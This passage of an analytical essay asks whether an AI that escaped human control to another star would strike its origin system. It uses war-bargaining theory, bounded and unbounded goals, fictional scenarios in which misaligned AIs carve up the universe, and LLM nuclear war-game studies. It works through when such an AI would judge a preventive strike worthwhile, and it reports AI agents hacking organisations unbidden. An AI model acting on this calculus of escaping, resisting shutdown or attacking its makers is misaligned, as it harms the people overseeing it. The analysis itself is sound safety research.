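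This assumes that neither side likes risk and that the prize can be divided. Stars are easy to divide, and Fearon points out that people can share even a single object by taking turns, paying each other or drawing lots. Mafia families seem to have used lotteries to divide construction contracts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) adds that a lottery with the same odds as the war, and none of its costs, is better for both sides even if they like risk. But the loser could still start a war.

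Fearon finds two main reasons why rational opponents fight anyway. They may have private information and a reason to hide it or lie about it. Or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both sides but neither can trust the other to keep it later.

### Private information across light-years

If both people in Fearon's example are sure they would win, each thinks fighting is worth $80, so no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Similarly, in 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by describing its strengths, because they had no reason to believe its claims. Revealing its war plan would also have made the plan less likely to work.

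Distance makes this problem worse, because each side's information about the other is years out of date. The AI might still imagine humanity as it was when the AI left, while people at home might imagine only a handful of probes. Either side could prove its strength by hitting an empty moon in the other's system. But this would show the other side what it needed to defend against, and would look exactly like an attack until the projectile hit.

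But better information doesn't always lead to peace. Powell notes that after a few years of civil war, the two sides usually know each other's abilities well and often keep fighting. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and went to war once it was confident that he wanted more than it would concede. People who fully understood what an escaped AI wanted might also decide to fight rather than concede it.

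### When a shift in power makes peace worse than war

Commitment problems can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other. In Fearon's model of preventive war, one side is growing stronger and can't credibly promise to hold back later.

Suppose the escaped AI and the origin system compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war keeps the prize from then on. A war in either period lowers the AI's total by 0.1. The AI's chance of winning falls from 0.8 in the first period to 0.3 in the second. If it attacks in the first period, its expected total is 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.

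If the AI keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, fighting would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the AI, so the origin system would offer it 0.2 and keep the rest. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the AI, and it does better by attacking.

The origin system would be willing to offer more than this. If it also loses 0.1 by going to war, it can expect only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting now, so it would rather promise the AI 0.6 in the second period and keep 0.4 for itself. The AI would also prefer this deal, because it would get 1.6 in total. But when the second period came, nothing would stop the origin system from keeping 0.8 instead of 0.4.

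If the AI's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, peace would be worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the same as war. The 0.6 threshold depends on who sets the terms in the second period. In Fearon's model the rising side makes the demands, but in Powell's model of preventive war the declining side makes the offers, so that side gains everything saved by avoiding war.

| AI's later chance of winning | War now | Peace, if the origin system sets the later terms | Peace, if the AI sets them |
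| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when, from one round to the next, one side's power grows by more than peace would save. In the last row, the value of war to the origin system rises by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, while peace saves only the 0.2 that the two sides would lose by fighting.

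Fearon writes that a declining state fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". Similarly, an escaped AI could attack an origin system that had no wish to destroy it, if the AI expected that system to become strong enough to demand most of the stars. This differs from the mutual fear in Ou's model, because the AI doesn't need to expect an attack.

A two-period model may be too short for an AI that plans far ahead. With ten periods, the origin system can still concede everything in the first, but the AI then faces nine periods of worse terms. If the origin system sets those terms, a fall from 0.8 to 0.77 is enough to make war the better choice for the AI.

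Powell gets a less alarming result by assuming that war permanently destroys a share of the prize. If a very patient side sets the later terms, a deal fails only when that side's chance of winning will fall by more than about 0.11 if war destroys a tenth of the prize, or 0.25 if it destroys a fifth. But if the prize is a whole galaxy, a war between two neighbouring systems would destroy almost none of it, so even a small shift in power could prevent a deal.

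### Which side is getting stronger?

The example requires an AI that is strong early and weaker later, but an AI that fled because it couldn't win at home starts out weak. If its chance of winning is no better than even, it never attacks in the two-period example, because one period of concessions is worth more to it than a war. The example best fits an AI that is far ahead of the people it left but expects them to build a powerful AI soon.

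Power could also shift the other way. If the AI spreads to hundreds of systems while its makers stay around the Sun, it becomes the rising side, and its makers have the motive for a preventive strike. The AI might then want to reassure them, but it would have as much trouble as the origin system making a believable promise.

Travel time weakens the case for striking, because the AI's chance of winning depends on how strong the origin system is when the weapons arrive. In the main example, the AI needs a chance of at least 0.65 to do better than the 1.2 it can get from peace. If its chance fell from 0.8 to 0.6 before its weapons arrived, attacking would be worth only 1.1.

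Signal delay has the opposite effect, because a shift in power that looks gradual at home could be a huge jump between one message and the next. Two countries can revise an agreement every month as their strength changes. At ten light-years, an offer and its answer take 20 years, which is long enough for a civilisation with capable AI to multiply its industry many times over.

Fearon mentions that the rising side can remove the motive for a preventive war by giving up some of its new strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too, for this reason. The origin system could similarly limit the number of collectors around the Sun, which the escaped AI could check with a telescope. It would be harder for the origin system to show that it had stopped improving its own AI.

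A strike also has to solve the commitment problem that motivated it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the usual theory of preventive war doesn't explain how fighting does this. If an escaped AI's strike set the origin system back by fifty years, it would only postpone the shift in power and would give the survivors a new reason for revenge.

Powell describes another cause of war, one that doesn't involve a shift in power. Deterring an opponent may take more resources than eliminating it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient sides prefers war if war would permanently destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend on arms. For example, if they spent 15% on arms for ever and a war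 would destroy 10%, at least one would rather fight. An AI that had to guard every settlement against the origin system could face this choice, but if a few defences were enough, they would take only a small share of its resources.

### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies these ideas to misaligned AIs on Earth with roughly human-level power. Much weaker AIs would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

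This restriction fits an escaped AI facing an equally capable AI at home better than one facing humans alone. An AI that didn't fear the humans would have little reason to bargain with them, but also little reason to attack them, since unoccupied stars are easier to take.

Goldstein expects both of Fearon's causes to be unusually strong between humans and AIs. Nobody knows how to turn AIs' scores on test tasks into a chance of winning a war. There has never been such a war to learn from, and people may be too sure of victory because they think of AIs as tools. AI abilities tend to grow with more computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and could grow much faster if AIs start improving themselves.

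Some disputes are hard to settle because the settlement itself would shift power. Goldstein's examples are whether an AI may improve itself and whether humans may keep an off switch. An escape ends the dispute over the off switch, since the humans left behind can't turn off a machine at another star, but the dispute over self-improvement remains because either side could keep improving itself in secret.

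The third cause in Goldstein's account is a lack of *focal points*, obvious stopping places that both sides expect each other to respect. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that limits such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas can keep a war from growing even if the enemies never discuss them. Goldstein gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both limit how they fight and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit how it fights only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

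Many familiar limits on war work because both sides have civilians, cities and land to lose. An AI may have none of these, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein also notes that armies usually get weaker the further they are from home, which helps keep the peace between distant countries but may not apply to AIs on Earth.

Both of these protections apply again when the AI has its own star. Light-years of empty space make an even clearer boundary than a coastline, and each side has settlements that the other could threaten in return. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that a war could stop at its border. An AI that settled another star would have taken such a territory for itself.

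Goldstein's other remedies would not all work as well over this distance:

| Cause of war | Remedy on Earth | Effect of interstellar distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement about who would win | Better tests of AI abilities, research into how AIs reason, and war games | Neither side can test the other's machines |
| Shifts in power | Slower growth in AI abilities and a ban on AIs improving themselves | Each side can see large structures, but not new software |
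| Missing focal points | Territory for AIs, and a clear difference between civilian and military AIs | Each side has its own stars, but may not know which machines are weapons |
| Too little to gain from peace | Trade, with property and contract rights for AIs | The two sides can trade information, but shipping goods takes years |

Goldstein also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that each side publish a list of what it would destroy in return for each possible attack. For example, one side could name the computing centre it would destroy if it lost a particular city. This could work between stars because each side can announce its list long before a crisis. The threats still have to be believable, and the victim has to survive with enough weapons to carry them out.

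### Drawing and policing a border in space

The simplest rule for dividing the stars is that each one belongs to whoever settles it first. Both sides could follow this rule without communicating, but it would encourage them to race, and the slower side might prefer to fight before it lost too much.

A boundary halfway between the two would stop the race, but might not be fair. The Sun is about 26,000 light-years from the centre of the Milky Way, so if the AI had settled towards the centre, a halfway boundary would give it most of the galaxy's stars. Nearby stars also move, often at 20 or 30 kilometres per second relative to the Sun. Over 100,000 years many would drift across a boundary fixed in space, so an agreement that listed each side's stars would last longer.

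Enforcing either kind of division is harder. If the origin system broke its promise to an AI ten light-years away and sent a probe to one of the AI's stars, any punishment would take about 21 years to arrive, and a single self-replicating probe could start many settlements.

Watching the destinations would be easier. Something like Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes could stop any craft that tried to land. This works without trust if defenders have the advantage, because each side only has to protect what it already holds. Stars that nobody has reached are the hardest to share, because only a promise not to settle them protects them.

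A deal would also have to bind everyone who could launch a probe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's two causes to argue that countries racing to build superintelligence face a serious risk of war, mainly because of commitment problems. If the countries at home can't trust one another, they will struggle to make a joint promise to an AI light-years away. In Powell's model of domestic politics, a ruling faction may also choose a wasteful war because winning would help it stay in power. The escaped AI would have similar trouble binding its distant copies to a deal if they no longer shared its aims.

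### Scenarios in which the AIs settle for space

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that ends with a division of the universe. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 from an American company and Deep-2 from a Chinese one, have enough weapons to do enormous damage, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. A third AI, Elara-3, serves the United States and its allies, and the other two expect to fall behind as it improves.

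The two misaligned AIs, Deep-2 and Agent-4, care little about Earth. They offer to leave it alone in return for 75% of the rest of the universe, 50% for Deep-2 and 25% for Agent-4. Elara-3 accepts and keeps the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The American government tells almost nobody about this part of the agreement.

A 75% share is a lot for two AIs with a 10% chance of winning. By Fearon's formula, the other side would have to value avoiding the war at more than 65% of everything at stake. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts this because it hates the death a war would cause and would rather take a small share than risk losing everything. An escaped AI could get similarly generous terms if it could threaten Earth and people cared much more about Earth than about distant stars.

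A public treaty to control AI development conceals the private deal, and a new AI called Consensus-1 enforces both. The three AIs design it together so that each can trust it. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so manufacturers spend nearly a year making chips that can't run anything else. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, and let foreign inspectors into the data centres. Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready to attack if the treaty fails.

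They also use an easier method to keep their alliance with each other. Until the final deal, neither can seize power alone, so each has a reason to keep cooperating. This would be harder to arrange between stars, because self-sufficient settlements don't need each other, unless an AI still relied on microchips from the origin system.

Alvin Anestrand's *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* imagines a more chaotic world, in which many weaker AIs are already operating outside human control when Agent-4 escapes. The threat from an escaped AI pushes the United States and China to cooperate earlier and helps them make a deal with each other. They eventually lead two equally powerful "half-worlds" that expand together into the solar system, supervised by a superintelligence bound by treaty.

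Anestrand considered having Agent-4 negotiate after its escape, but leaned towards having it lie low because revealing itself could provoke a worldwide shutdown of AI chips. Any escaped AI that wants a deal has to make contact first, which may help its opponents find it.

These stories help show what a deal would need, but not how likely one is. AI Futures Project says 2027 was not its median forecast for superhuman AI, and that it kept the date to study other changes to an earlier scenario. It also thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into world war, and chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to work out. Each story depends on a long chain of events, and a different choice at any point could change the ending.

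An escaped AI would also lack an enforcer that both sides could verify, which is the main thing that makes the AI Futures deal work. Consensus-1 can enforce the division because all the parties are still on Earth, where they can inspect one another's chips and agree on what runs on them. An AI ten light-years away could receive the code for a similar enforcer by radio, but neither side could check that the other was running it. The best time to set up an enforcer would be before the first probes left, and an AI that fled in secret would have missed that chance.

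## How bounded and unbounded aims change the answer

A war over the stars, or a deal to divide them, matters only to an AI that wants more stars than it can easily get. An *unbounded aim* is one that an AI can always advance further with more resources. The stock example in writing on AI risk is making as many paperclips as possible. A *bounded aim* is one that an AI can meet fully, or almost fully, with limited resources, space or time. An AI with a bounded aim would often be harmless once it had a star of its own. But it would still want to keep that star, and it would sometimes attack when a more ambitious AI would not.

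### Five ways to want less than everything

An AI might want a fixed amount of something, such as enough computers to run itself and one simulated world. If a single star can power them, a rival could take every other star in the galaxy and the AI would still have everything it wants. If the AI attacked the origin system, it could lose all of this, because that system might retaliate against the star the AI needs.

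An AI might instead care only about one place, such as the star system where it has settled. A rival's actions elsewhere then matter to it only if they threaten that place. This AI has even more to fear from a reprisal than one that can use any star, because it can't keep a spare for a place it values for its own sake.

Other aims have a time limit. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to become a better player. Similarly, an AI that cared only about the next fifty years would lose nothing to a rival that arrived in a hundred. If it attacked, it would use up resources and risk a reprisal during the years it cared about, perhaps for a benefit that came too late.

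Caring less about the distant future is different from having a deadline. Bostrom argues that an agent that discounts the future at a fixed yearly rate would never stop expanding, because it discounts the resources needed to launch a probe in the far future at the same rate as the resources the probe would gather. This reasoning doesn't cover a strike, because the AI would use resources on weapons now and get most of the benefit much later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, losing a star to a rival in 225 years matters about a tenth as much as losing one today. A moderately impatient AI might therefore keep expanding forever and never find a strike worthwhile.

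With diminishing returns, each extra star system is worth less than the one before. Suppose an AI values every doubling of its territory equally, so that going from one system to two matters as much as going from 500 to 1,000. A rival will take half of the 1,000 systems the AI would otherwise hold. A strike would certainly prevent this, but might bring a reprisal that leaves the AI with one system. An AI that valued every system equally would accept up to a 50% chance of the reprisal. The AI that values doublings equally would accept only 10%, because it would lose one doubling to the rival but almost ten in the reprisal.

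An AI can also be averse to risk, preferring a smaller certain gain to a gamble with a higher average. In the standard theory of choice this amounts to the same thing as diminishing returns, since both describe the same preferences between gambles. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends a strong form of it, in which the utility of wealth *w* is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*),

where *α* sets the degree of caution. With *α* at 0.01 per dollar, an AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the whole universe. Its utility can never rise above 1, and $394 already gives it 98% of that. A rival expansion would cost such an AI almost nothing it valued as long as it kept a little for itself, while a failed attack could cost it nearly everything.

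### Why a modest aim can still call for a galaxy

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) restates the 2008 argument behind Bostrom's instrumental goals. The example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to permanently stop a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. It also has a reason to reach resources in space before anyone else, because whoever arrives first can keep others out. Omohundro expects an AI to act on these "drives" unless something explicitly opposes them.

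Bostrom extends the argument from unbounded aims, such as winning as many games as possible, to modest ones. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to compute better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences around it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the count. Each check would be less useful than the last, but if the AI had nothing better to do, it would have no reason to stop. Self-replicating probes would also make extra resources so easy to collect that even a tiny benefit could justify the effort.

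*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models part of this mathematically. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent spends resources on actions in each one. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent tries to maximise the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that needs some resources to start but later produces at least as many as it used, like building solar panels. The paper proves that an agent that is indifferent to a region can add a cheap lunch there, using resources it has to spare, without ending up worse off. If the extra resources would help it anywhere else, it does better by taking them.

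The model assumes that a region can never destroy more than the agent spends there. This leaves out the main danger of attacking another star, which is that the origin system could fire back at the AI's other settlements. The theorem is therefore a much better explanation of why an indifferent AI would take an undefended star than of why it would attack a defended one.

A modest AI that wants near-certainty may devote more resources to security than an ambitious one. Suppose an AI needs one star, holds 1,000, and has a 0.2% chance of losing them all. If using the other 999 for defence would halve that chance, it should do so, because it has no other use for them. An AI that wanted as many stars as possible would not give up 999 of them to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. When the modest AI decides whether to strike, the resources it would put into weapons and the growth it would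 lose therefore barely matter. It only has to compare the danger that a strike would remove with the danger that it would add.

An AI can put unlimited resources into its security without attacking anyone, by building backups, lookouts and shields. It has a reason to strike only if that would make it safer still. Bostrom's argument about endless checking also depends on another check doing no harm, whereas a strike might provoke a reprisal.

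### Useful resources and reasons for war

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that these drives are less threatening when an AI might win a conflict but can't be confident of it. The choice to attack then depends on how the AI values cooperation relative to victory and defeat. If defeat is worth 0 to it and victory 1, it should attack only when its chance of winning exceeds the value of cooperation. An AI that gets 99% of what it could ever want from one star needs more than a 99% chance of victory. If cooperation would leave an AI with only 5% of what it wants, a 6% chance is enough. If reliably safe AIs prove infeasible, Shulman suggests building ones whose demands take few resources to meet, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between the value of cooperating and the value of winning.

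The value of peace also depends on whether it will last. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 essay about AIs on Earth, accounts for this. If developers satisfy 99% of an AI's wants and the AI is 90% sure that they will keep doing so, it should try to take over only if its chance of success is above 89%. An escaped AI satisfies its own wants, so it only has to trust that people will leave it alone. If it thought there was a 50% chance that they would, a 50% chance of victory would be enough to make it attack.

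Grace doubts that real AIs would pursue any goal so single-mindedly. No system can calculate the best action in every situation, so each one only approximates a perfect goal-seeker. Some might do useful work through a huge set of fixed responses, without looking for new routes to a goal. Pressures may make AIs more consistent over time, but Grace points out that their strength is limited and that nobody has shown it is enough to cause a disaster.

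The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will pursue it whatever they must sacrifice to get it. Thorstad would benefit from more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law also matter. Thorstad finds that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model doesn't show that AIs would seek power to a catastrophic degree. One complaint about such models is that they assume an AI could overpower humanity but couldn't understand why it shouldn't.

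These objections count against any claim that most AIs would attack. They are weaker for an AI that has already escaped, because its escape is evidence about its aims. A system of fixed responses probably couldn't have found its way out of the solar system, and an AI that cared only about the next few years would have had little reason to spend decades travelling. Thorstad's bank example also depends on the agent having other values that forbid robbery. A misaligned AI might have such values, but one that broke out against its makers' wishes is less likely to have them.

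A narrow aversion to attacking would be a weaker safeguard than a bounded aim. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) describes an AI that feels nauseous whenever it changes its own source code. It treats the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to do what it can't. An ambitious AI that couldn't bear to launch weapons might likewise build a probe to launch them. An AI with a bounded aim that already had everything it wanted would have no reason to look for a way around a limit on attacking.

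### Training AIs to be easily satisfied

Some researchers want to build these limits into AIs from the start. Forethought argues that people could then afford to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount and had a 50% chance of taking over would turn down anything less than half the universe. The risk-averse AI in Forethought's example would accept about ten cents a day. Forethought concedes that payment wouldn't work with an AI that was almost certain it would win. Nobody could pay an AI at another star, but it might still be cautious if its preferences survived the escape.

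A risk-averse AI may still want to take over. In another of Forethought's examples, such an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones, so it might want to take over to prevent red ones. Forethought replies that if the AI cooperates, it can spend its pay on blue paperclips, which makes a future with red ones less bad, and that a very risk-averse AI values this almost as much as preventing the red ones.

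That reply is weaker for an escaped AI, which can make blue paperclips at its own star whether or not it attacks. Staying at peace protects its supply only if an attack would put the star at risk. If it feared that a rival would fill the galaxy with something it hated, its aversion to risk could lead it to attack.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests a limit related to time, which is to train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they last equally long. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such agents ignore how likely they are to last longer, and argues that they would therefore not resist shutdown. An escaped AI with such preferences wouldn't attack just to survive longer, but it might still attack to control more stars while it lasted.

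Training has had some success in making current models more cautious. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families to match them. The Gemma models took on the character much more readily than the Qwen models. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which would tend to limit how far into the future their aims extend.

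*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures how much of a gamble's average value a model will give up for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 10% to 24%. Two smaller open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. An AI that still gave up only 24% when the universe was at stake would accept 38% of the universe for certain in place of an even chance of winning all of it. The AI in Forethought's example would accept about $69 in place of the same chance. Present models are far less cautious than Forethought's AI at the stakes tested, but nobody can safely test them with a real chance to take over.

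An AI that is mostly satisfied may also act on its remaining ambitions. Redwood Research warns that if the 90% of an AI's wants that are easy to satisfy are met, its behavior could then depend on the other 10%, although it would still be careful not to lose what it has. Suppose an AI gets 90% of its utility from keeping one star and 10% from its share of 1,000 stars, and a rival will take 200 of them. If a strike were sure to stop the rival, this AI would accept at most a 2% risk of losing everything to carry it out, while an AI that cared only about its share of the 1,000 stars would accept up to 20%.

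### The same strike for two AIs

Suppose two AIs have the same weapons and face the same opponent. One values star systems in proportion to their number, and the other wants only one system. Either would hold 1,000 systems if nobody interfered. The origin system will expand and take 400 of them, and there is also a 1% chance that it will destroy the AI completely.

A strike leaves the AI with 100 fewer systems, counting both weapons and lost growth, and has a 60% chance of ending both dangers. If the strike fails, the expansion goes ahead and there is a 20% chance that a reprisal destroys the AI. All of these numbers are invented.

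The ambitious AI can expect 594 systems if it waits (0.99 × 600) and 700 if it attacks (0.6 × 900 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 500), so it attacks. The satisfied AI has a 99% chance of keeping its one system if it waits and a 92% chance if it attacks (1 − 0.4 × 0.2), so it leaves the origin alone. The table shows what happens when these conditions change in turn.

| Change | Ambitious AI's expected systems: wait / strike | Satisfied AI's chance of keeping its system: wait / strike | Who attacks |
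| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 594 / 700 | 99% / 92% | Only the ambitious AI |
| The strike has a 96% chance of success | 594 / 880 | 99% / 99.2% | Both |
| A failed strike has a 90% chance of bringing a fatal reprisal | 594 / 560 | 99% / 64% | Neither |
| The origin won't expand, but has a 10% chance of destroying the AI | 900 / 828 | 90% / 92% | Only the satisfied AI |

The weapons in the last row are no better than those in the first. The AI has no territory to protect, so the strike only raises its chance of survival by two percentage points, and the ambitious AI won't give up 100 systems for that. The satisfied AI would give up any number of systems it didn't need, so, like the civilisations in Ou's model, it attacks whenever attacking is safer.

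Striking could still be safer for a satisfied AI with backups. If copies at other stars cut the risks of waiting and of striking by 90%, the AI would have a 1% chance of destruction if it waited and 0.8% if it struck. But with so little to gain, even a mild dislike of killing could stop it.

Hiding helps more, because it makes waiting safer without making a strike safer. In the last row, if hiding halved the chance that the origin destroyed the AI, the AI would have a 95% chance of surviving by waiting and would no longer attack. A satisfied AI can also hide more easily than an ambitious one, because it doesn't need to build around hundreds of stars.

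### Aims that concern the origin system

Some aims, most obviously revenge, would give the AI an interest in the origin system itself. But a misaligned AI wouldn't necessarily want revenge, because most unintended goals needn't concern the AI's makers. Bostrom observes that members of a social species might well resent those who take advantage of them, but that an artificial mind need not care about such things.

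An AI could remove a threat without anger, just as a coffee-fetching robot described on the If Anyone Builds It website avoids an oncoming truck without a survival instinct. Once the threat was gone, the AI would have no reason to keep punishing anyone.

An AI could still come to want revenge in other ways. Bostrom notes that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Training on human writing may also have surprising effects. Forethought describes an experiment in which AIs trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish for the destruction of all civilisation.

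Deterrence could produce something close to revenge too. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make its promises believable by adopting a final goal of keeping them and letting others verify that it has this goal. An AI could make its threats believable in the same way. If someone attacked it anyway, it would carry out the threat even though punishing the attacker no longer served its other goals.

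If the origin system were weak, an AI that feared it would have little reason to attack, but an AI that hated it would find it an easy victim. An AI motivated by hatred would also be in less of a hurry. It could settle other stars for centuries and return with overwhelming force, unless it expected its victims to spread or arm themselves faster than it could.

An AI that left a task unfinished is more likely to come back than to destroy the Earth. Grace imagines AIs that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible or to win an election for the Democratic Party. Such an AI might flee to avoid shutdown, but to do its job from another star it would still have to influence events on Earth. Destroying the Earth would ruin the task, so the AI would be more likely to seek control of the planet or try to persuade people by radio. Small details of the goal could matter a lot. Omohundro's chess robot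 needs people who are alive and willing to play if only games against humans count, but it can play anywhere if games against its own copies count too.

An AI that wants to preserve the origin system could also be dangerous. It might defend the Earth against other attackers, but it might also forbid change. Grace mentions an AI that takes people's inaction as a sign that they want nothing to change, and crushes any effort to improve things. From another star, such an AI might destroy shipyards and laboratories to keep everything else the same. Forethought gives the more extreme example of an AI that cares only about human welfare but is very averse to risk. It might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse fate.

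### Copies that no longer agree

An escaped AI might be clear about whether to attack the origin system when it leaves, but its copies might disagree a thousand years later. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect an AI to guard its goals, because a future version with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. It could store its goals in several places and check them for errors. Software is easy to copy exactly, so the copies' goals would more likely drift apart through learning, redesign and centuries of different experience than through copying errors. Omohundro also says a defeated AI might accept changes to its goals to avoid destruction, so a settlement that lost a war to the origin system could end up with partly human aims.

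Copies can also conflict without any drift if each wants something for itself. Forethought distinguishes between copies that care equally about resources going to any of them and copies that care only about their own. If each copy wants one star of its own, a thousand copies together want a thousand stars. A bounded aim could therefore lead to as much expansion as an unbounded one if the AI kept copying itself.

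Expansion would also favour the copies that wanted more. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 copies are content and stop multiplying, while the other ten have drifted towards wanting more and double in number every 50 years. After 500 years, there would be 10,240 ambitious copies, or 91% of the total. The AI's attitude towards the origin system when it left would then be a poor guide to what most of its descendants would do.

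A single aggressive settlement could start a war. If each of 100 settlements has an independent 2% chance of developing aims that favour attack, the chance that at least one does is 87%. The origin system might not know which settlement had attacked, so peaceful copies could suffer in the reprisal and would have a reason to restrain aggressive ones. Bostrom mentions that a dominant AI unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would make a breakup worse. For the same reason, an escaped AI might send out copies that couldn't build interstellar weapons, but those copies would be less able to defend themselves if the origin system attacked.

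## What experiments and incidents with present AI systems can show

The case for an attack assumes that an escaped AI would see a successor or rival as a threat, and it is strongest if the AI has far-reaching aims of its own. Nobody can test either premise on an AI at another star, but researchers have tested weaker versions on present systems. They have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries, and have told models that newer ones might replace them. In 2026, AI agents (language models that can run programs and carry out tasks) broke into the computers of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

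### Leaders in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

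| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching the level of strategic nuclear threats | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times because the simulation replaced the extreme step it had chosen with a more violent one. The simulation sometimes made such replacements to imitate accidents.

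Some of the games tested the motive for preventive war directly by making one country rise while the other declined. In all of these games, models argued for acting before the balance shifted. However, the scenario already included that argument. Claude wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable. The games therefore show that models can follow the logic of preventive war when it is given to them, but not that they would fear a rising rival or arrive at that logic themselves.

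Gemini and Claude responded differently when they played against each other in a scenario about fear of a first strike. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. On the fourth turn, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a fixed end. An escaped AI would have no final turn, but it would face something similar if a rival were about to launch. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

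The results also give little reason to expect the two sides to bargain. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. But every game had a winner, decided if necessary by comparing the players' final positions, so the games may understate the appeal of compromise.

Models are much less warlike when they make a single decision. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, and no model chose to use them more than 1.9% of the time.

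Part of this gap arises because each game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using such weapons each turn would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games. Payne found much higher rates, so the back-and-forth with an opponent, or the way Payne described the stakes, probably matters too.

Individual decisions also varied a lot. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and seven of the eight models were most willing to choose nuclear options when advising North Korea. These results suggest that the models were partly playing the leader they had been given and had no settled policy on striking first. Language may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and Jensen and colleagues cite research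 in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives the players a simpler choice, closer to the one in Ou's model. In each round, every player picks "attack" or "do nothing", and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. In their private reasoning, the LLMs sometimes argued for striking first as a precaution and sometimes tried to keep the peace. Some were far more aggressive than others, but changes to the rules affected them in similar ways. Letting the players talk made simultaneous attacks rarer, while adding a third player made them more common.

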